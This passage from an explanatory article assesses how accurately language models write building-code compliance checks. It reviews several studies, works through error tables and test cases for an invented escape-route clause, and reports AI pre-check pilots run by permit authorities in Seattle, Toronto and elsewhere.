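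Other functions failed because the data was missing or had an unexpected label. One test building stored slab thickness under the German word "Dicke", where the function did not look. Another gave a stair's riser height as 0.55 m in one field and a maximum of 0.18 m in another. The 0.55 may be in feet, which would make it 168 mm. The function for riser heights found all three violations in the test buildings but also flagged about seven compliant elements. Two more functions relied on IFC's record of which walls and doors surround a room. Many files leave this record incomplete, and the function for large spaces found only 4 of 25 violations.

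Fuchs and colleagues did not measure separately how often the agent misread the text. The closest case is a rule against components inside a room where they don't belong. Solibri's version also flags rooms that do not touch the slab below, but the agent's instructions did not mention this, so the agent had to guess it from the list of violations. The error came from missing text rather than a misreading. The answer key also reflects Solibri's interpretation and tolerances, so a function based on a different but reasonable reading would lose points.

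The three causes produce errors in different places:

| Cause | Example | Where the verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| text misread | the hospital phrase left out of the escape-route clause | every building where that part of the clause matters |
| data missing or labelled differently | thickness stored under "Dicke" | buildings that follow that labelling convention |
| crude geometry | a box in place of an L-shaped room | buildings with awkward shapes |

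Stronger models than GLM-4.7 are now available and would probably write better geometry code. They could also search for a thickness under names in several languages. But the Munich rules are short, and none has an exception to an exception. The study therefore shows how well an agent can apply a simple rule to a complicated building, but gives little evidence about nested clauses.

### Code that runs and gives the wrong answer

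Alnuzha and Bloch (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs for Adaptive Design Review*, found a similar gap between stored values and geometry. They built an add-in for Revit in which a designer types a requirement in ordinary language. If the system already has a matching rule, it runs the saved code. If not, Google's Gemini 3 Pro writes new code, and the designer decides whether to save it. The researchers tried four new requirements five times each:

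| Requirement | Correct | Ran but gave wrong verdicts | Never compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete beams have a span ratio below 20 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Doors are at least 32 inches wide | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Bathroom doors open outwards | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Bathroom doors don't hit furniture or fixtures | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Gemini got 14 of the 20 attempts right (70%). It succeeded every time on the two requirements that need only stored values and simple arithmetic, and 60% and 20% of the time on the two spatial ones. It identified the right kind of object to check in all 20 attempts.

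Only one of the six failures produced an error message. The system sends such messages back to Gemini, which gets up to three attempts to write code that compiles. In the other five, the code compiled and ran but gave wrong verdicts, so only a person who knew the right answer could have caught the errors.

Some of the correct results may be due to luck. Every bathroom door in the test building opened outwards, so a rule that passed every door without checking which way it opened would have counted as correct. Alnuzha and Bloch later ran each successful rule on a second building, and the results matched their manual check. That would rule out luck here only if some of the second building's bathroom doors opened inwards.

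In an older study, *Large Language Model-Driven Code Compliance Checking in Building Information Modeling*, Madireddy, Kim and colleagues (2025) had eight models write Revit scripts. They used 12 rules and two buildings, a house and an office, and compared the models on five of the rules. Their success rate is the number of scripts that ran divided by the number of attempts, so it doesn't show whether the scripts' verdicts were right. A model that needed six corrections before its script worked scored 1 in 7, or 14%. Grok did best, with an average of 77%, and two models never produced a working script.

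At least one printed result looks wrong. The rule requires "the required exit" of a home to be at least 36 inches (914 mm) wide, but the script checked every door in the house. It flagged nine doors, including two that are only 400 mm wide and can hardly be exits. Most of the nine are probably false fails, because the script didn't limit the check to the required exit.

Madireddy and colleagues also had a language model write a compliance report for this rule. Their prompt mentioned "building standards" but gave no limit. The report accepted doors 0.90 m wide, which is less than 914 mm, and gave the width of the failing doors as 0.70 m in one sentence and 0.78 m in the next. Errors can therefore enter in the report, after the rule has run.

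The other option is to skip the stored rule and ask a language model for the answer each time. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Building Code Review*, asked several models how much lighting power the US energy standard ASHRAE 90.1 allows in a bank of 500 m². The answers were 5,500, 7,585, 5,400 and 3,019 watts. The answer depended on which table the model used, and some models used one meant for rating a building's overall performance, not for setting a design limit. A bank with 5,000 watts of lighting would pass under three of the four answers.

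The correct answer is 3,019 watts. Wan and colleagues got it consistently when an agent passed the question to COMcheck, the US Department of Energy's checking program. The agent only had to work out the floor area, the building type and the edition of the standard. The agent can still get units wrong. The metric edition sets a limit of 2,300 m², while the other edition sets it at 25,000 square feet, or 2,323 m², so a building of 2,310 m² is above one limit and below the other. COMcheck also covers only the rules people have already written into it, and the comparison used only one question.

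### Wrong versions of the escape-route clause

The Munich rules do not show what happens when a model misreads a nested clause, but the invented escape-route clause can. It requires 900 mm, or 800 mm if the room has sprinklers and holds fewer than 50 people, unless the room is in a hospital. Here are three plausible mistakes:

- Version A drops the exception and always requires 900 mm.
- Version B keeps the exception but drops "unless the room is in a hospital".
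- Version C reads "and" as "or", so either sprinklers or fewer than 50 people is enough outside a hospital.

The table shows the results for a door 850 mm wide in all eight kinds of room:

| Sprinklered | Fewer than 50 people | Hospital | Correct rule | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | pass | false fail | pass | pass |
| yes | yes | yes | fail | fail | false pass | fail |
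| yes | no | no | fail | fail | fail | false pass |
| no | yes | no | fail | fail | fail | false pass |
| yes | no | yes | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| no | yes | yes | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| no | no | no | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| no | no | yes | fail | fail | fail | fail |

The correct rule passes the door in one kind of room. Version A wrongly fails it there, version B wrongly passes it in one other kind of room, and version C does so in two.

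Suppose a tester tries a 1,000 mm door, which is clearly wide enough, and a 750 mm door, which is clearly too narrow. All four versions pass the first and fail the second in all eight kinds of room, so none of the 16 tests gives a wrong verdict. The versions differ only for doors from 800 mm up to just under 900 mm. The reversed comparison in the New Zealand gully-trap rule was easier to catch because it would have failed almost any ordinary test.

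A score based on matching phrases would rank the three versions in reverse order. Version A, which has only the escape route and 900 mm, would get an F1 of 50%, and version C, which has every phrase, would get 100%. But version A's only mistake is a false fail, while version C has the most false passes.

### Twenty clauses and many buildings

A design has to meet many clauses at once. If each rule has a 95% chance of being right, and errors in different rules are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is

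0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36%.

The next table adds the figures for 67 rules, the number of compliance checks that Seattle set up in a trial described below.

| Chance that each rule is right | All 20 right | All 67 right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 36% | 3% |
| 99% | 82% | 51% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 94% |

Errors tend to cluster, so more sets of rules would be entirely right than the table suggests. Clustering does not change the average number of wrong rules, which is one for 20 rules at 95% accuracy.

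Errors in the steps of a check compound in the same way. If a rule is right 95% of the time, the data it needs is present under the expected label 90% of the time, and the geometry is right 90% of the time, then all three are right only about 77% of the time.

A wrong rule does not always produce a wrong verdict. Version B gives the right verdict for an office block, and SNACC missed only one violation although 21 of its requirements had errors. This makes a wrong rule harder to notice, because it can give the right verdict for many buildings before it gets one wrong, such as a hospital with 850 mm doors.

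When that happens, the rule makes the same mistake in every such hospital. If 50 hospitals each have 20 such doors, version B produces 1,000 false passes from a single missing phrase. A second official checking the same plans may catch what the first overlooked, but rerunning a saved function gives the same answer and doesn't reveal the error. Whoever finds the error has to correct it only once, and can then rerun the check on every earlier building if the authority has kept the models.

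Alnuzha and Bloch designed their system for this kind of reuse. After a designer approves a rule, other designers can run it on later projects without calling a language model. The system labels each rule as written by AI and approved by a user, and records the date. These records make a faulty rule easier to trace, but anyone who trusts the approval will repeat the error.

### Ways to catch a wrong rule

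Expert review is the usual safeguard. Alnuzha and Bloch point out that the expert can compare the verdicts with what is known about the building, without having to read code. But a review of results covers only the cases in that building. An expert who approves version B after trying it on a school has not tested the hospital phrase. Reading the rule would show that the phrase is missing, though an "or" in place of an "and" is easy to overlook.

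They also recommend planting violations in a test model on purpose, as Jiansong Zhang did for SNACC. The violations need to be close to the limits, and the tests should include compliant designs too, because version A fails nothing except a door that ought to pass. For the escape-route clause, seven tests catch all three wrong versions and several other likely mistakes:

| Width | On an escape route | Sprinklered | People | Hospital | Correct result | Mistake it catches |
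|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 mm | no | no | 30 | no | pass | applying the rule to every door |
| 900 mm | yes | no | 49 | no | pass | requiring more than 900 mm |
| 899 mm | yes | no | 49 | no | fail | reading "and" as "or", or forgetting the sprinklers |
| 800 mm | yes | yes | 49 | no | pass | dropping the exception |
| 799 mm | yes | yes | 49 | no | fail | losing the 800 mm minimum |
| 899 mm | yes | yes | 50 | no | fail | reading "fewer than 50" as "50 or fewer" |
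| 899 mm | yes | yes | 49 | yes | fail | dropping or misplacing the hospital phrase |

The tests start from a case that only just passes, then change one fact at a time. Even so, one sentence needs seven test doors, and somebody has to work out the right answer for each. If that person misreads the clause in the same way as the language model, the faulty rule will pass the tests. The tests also can't settle which side of the door "the room" is on. Finding a labelling problem like "Dicke" takes building models from different designers and software, because a tidy test model would not reveal it.

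Comparing several versions of a rule can find the revealing cases automatically. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine language models each turn ten provisions of EU law into trees of conditions joined by "and" and "or". The provisions concern subjects such as data protection and consumer contracts, not buildings. Another language model matched conditions with the same meaning across the trees. A solver, a program that searches for combinations of facts that satisfy a formula, then looked for every case where two trees gave different answers.

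For the correct escape-route rule and version B, the two answers differ exactly when

800 ≤ *w* < 900 ∧ *S* ∧ *n* < 50 ∧ *H*,

that is, for a door of 800 mm up to just under 900 mm in a sprinklered hospital room that holds fewer than 50 people. The expert no longer has to compare two formulas and can simply decide whether that door should pass. Vernie and Grabmair had a language model write up such cases as short stories about invented people and companies.

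About half of the pairs of trees that shared enough conditions to compare were logically equivalent. The others disagreed in at least one case, and trees with very similar structures could still disagree in many. In one case, Kimi K2.5 made the same kind of mistake as version C, but in reverse. It required two conditions for a contract term to count as not individually negotiated, although either one is enough. In another case, eight models split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act bans a system that sorts people by race for the police. Lawyers also disagree about that clause, so the split pointed to an ambiguity in the law.

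Vernie and Grabmair acknowledge that if every model makes the same mistake, the versions agree and the solver does not detect it. In the contract case, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1 both treated a rule about pre-drafted terms as the full definition, so comparing them could not reveal the error. Similarly, if every model skipped the hospital phrase, their versions would agree on every door. The matching step also depends on a language model, and the researchers could check whether its matches were consistent but not whether they were correct.

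### What permit authorities publish

Several cities and counties in North America now offer AI checks to building permit applicants. In 2025, LA County let residents rebuilding after the fires upload their drawings to a tool from Archistar, and told them they would help train the AI model (LA County, 2025). In a later presentation, the county listed the need for human review of the tool's reports and asked, "How are we checking the program for Accuracy?"

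In Ontario, the City of Kingston's *City to launch innovative platform to enhance review processes* describes a tool that screens applications for small homes, with mid-rise buildings to follow in autumn 2026. The tool does not approve applications, and qualified staff check each one before final approval. The City of Toronto's *Building Permit Application Pre-Check* (updated in August 2026) offers a voluntary check for residential buildings with up to two homes. The tool, made by CivCheck, labels each item "likely compliant", "needs attention" or "not compliant", and applicants can explain why a requirement does not apply. The city gives no error rates but warns that the tool may miss problems, and says that its staff review every application in full and make all final decisions.

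Seattle has published results in its *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report*, which covers a trial of the same company's software from March to October 2025. The software uses AI to read PDF plans, then applies fixed checks that CivCheck's staff set up. The results combine errors in reading drawings with errors in the rules, so they don't show how well a language model writes rules.

The trial ran 1,262 compliance checks on 57 applications, and compared the software's verdicts with those of the city's reviewers:

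| Result | Share of checks | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Software and reviewers agreed | 91.7% | 1,157 |
| Software passed something that needed correction | 6.4% | 81 |
| Software flagged something that reviewers approved | 1.9% | 24 |

The software produced about 1.4 false passes per application, and more than three for every false fail. The 6.4% is a share of all checks, so the software must have missed a larger share of real violations. If one check in five involved a violation, it would have missed about a third of them. The city doesn't publish the number of violations needed to calculate the actual share. CivCheck also adjusted its checks during the trial to match the reviewers' interpretations, which improved the results over time.

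In a second test, the software looked for missing or incomplete documents in 29 applications. City staff had recorded 90 reasons for sending these back. The software found 48 of them and missed 7 others that it had been set up to look for, which gives the city's figure of 87%. The remaining 35 were outside its scope, so it found 53% of the total.

It also asked for four land surveys that staff had waived. One was for a site with steep slopes, where the city normally requires a survey. Staff consulted the geotechnical team and decided the slopes did not matter because the work was entirely inside an existing basement, an exception the rules did not include.

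The software did not replace the normal review, and would not do so in the next stage. A false pass would therefore usually lead to another round of corrections for the applicant, not a violation in the finished building. This depends on reviewers still checking everything. In a focus group, Seattle city staff worried that reviewers might concentrate on the listed items, and that applicants might assume a completed checklist meant their design complied with the code. The city recommended a larger trial with real applicants, but only for checking that applications are complete. It left out compliance checks, partly because it would have to explain carefully to applicants what a pass means.
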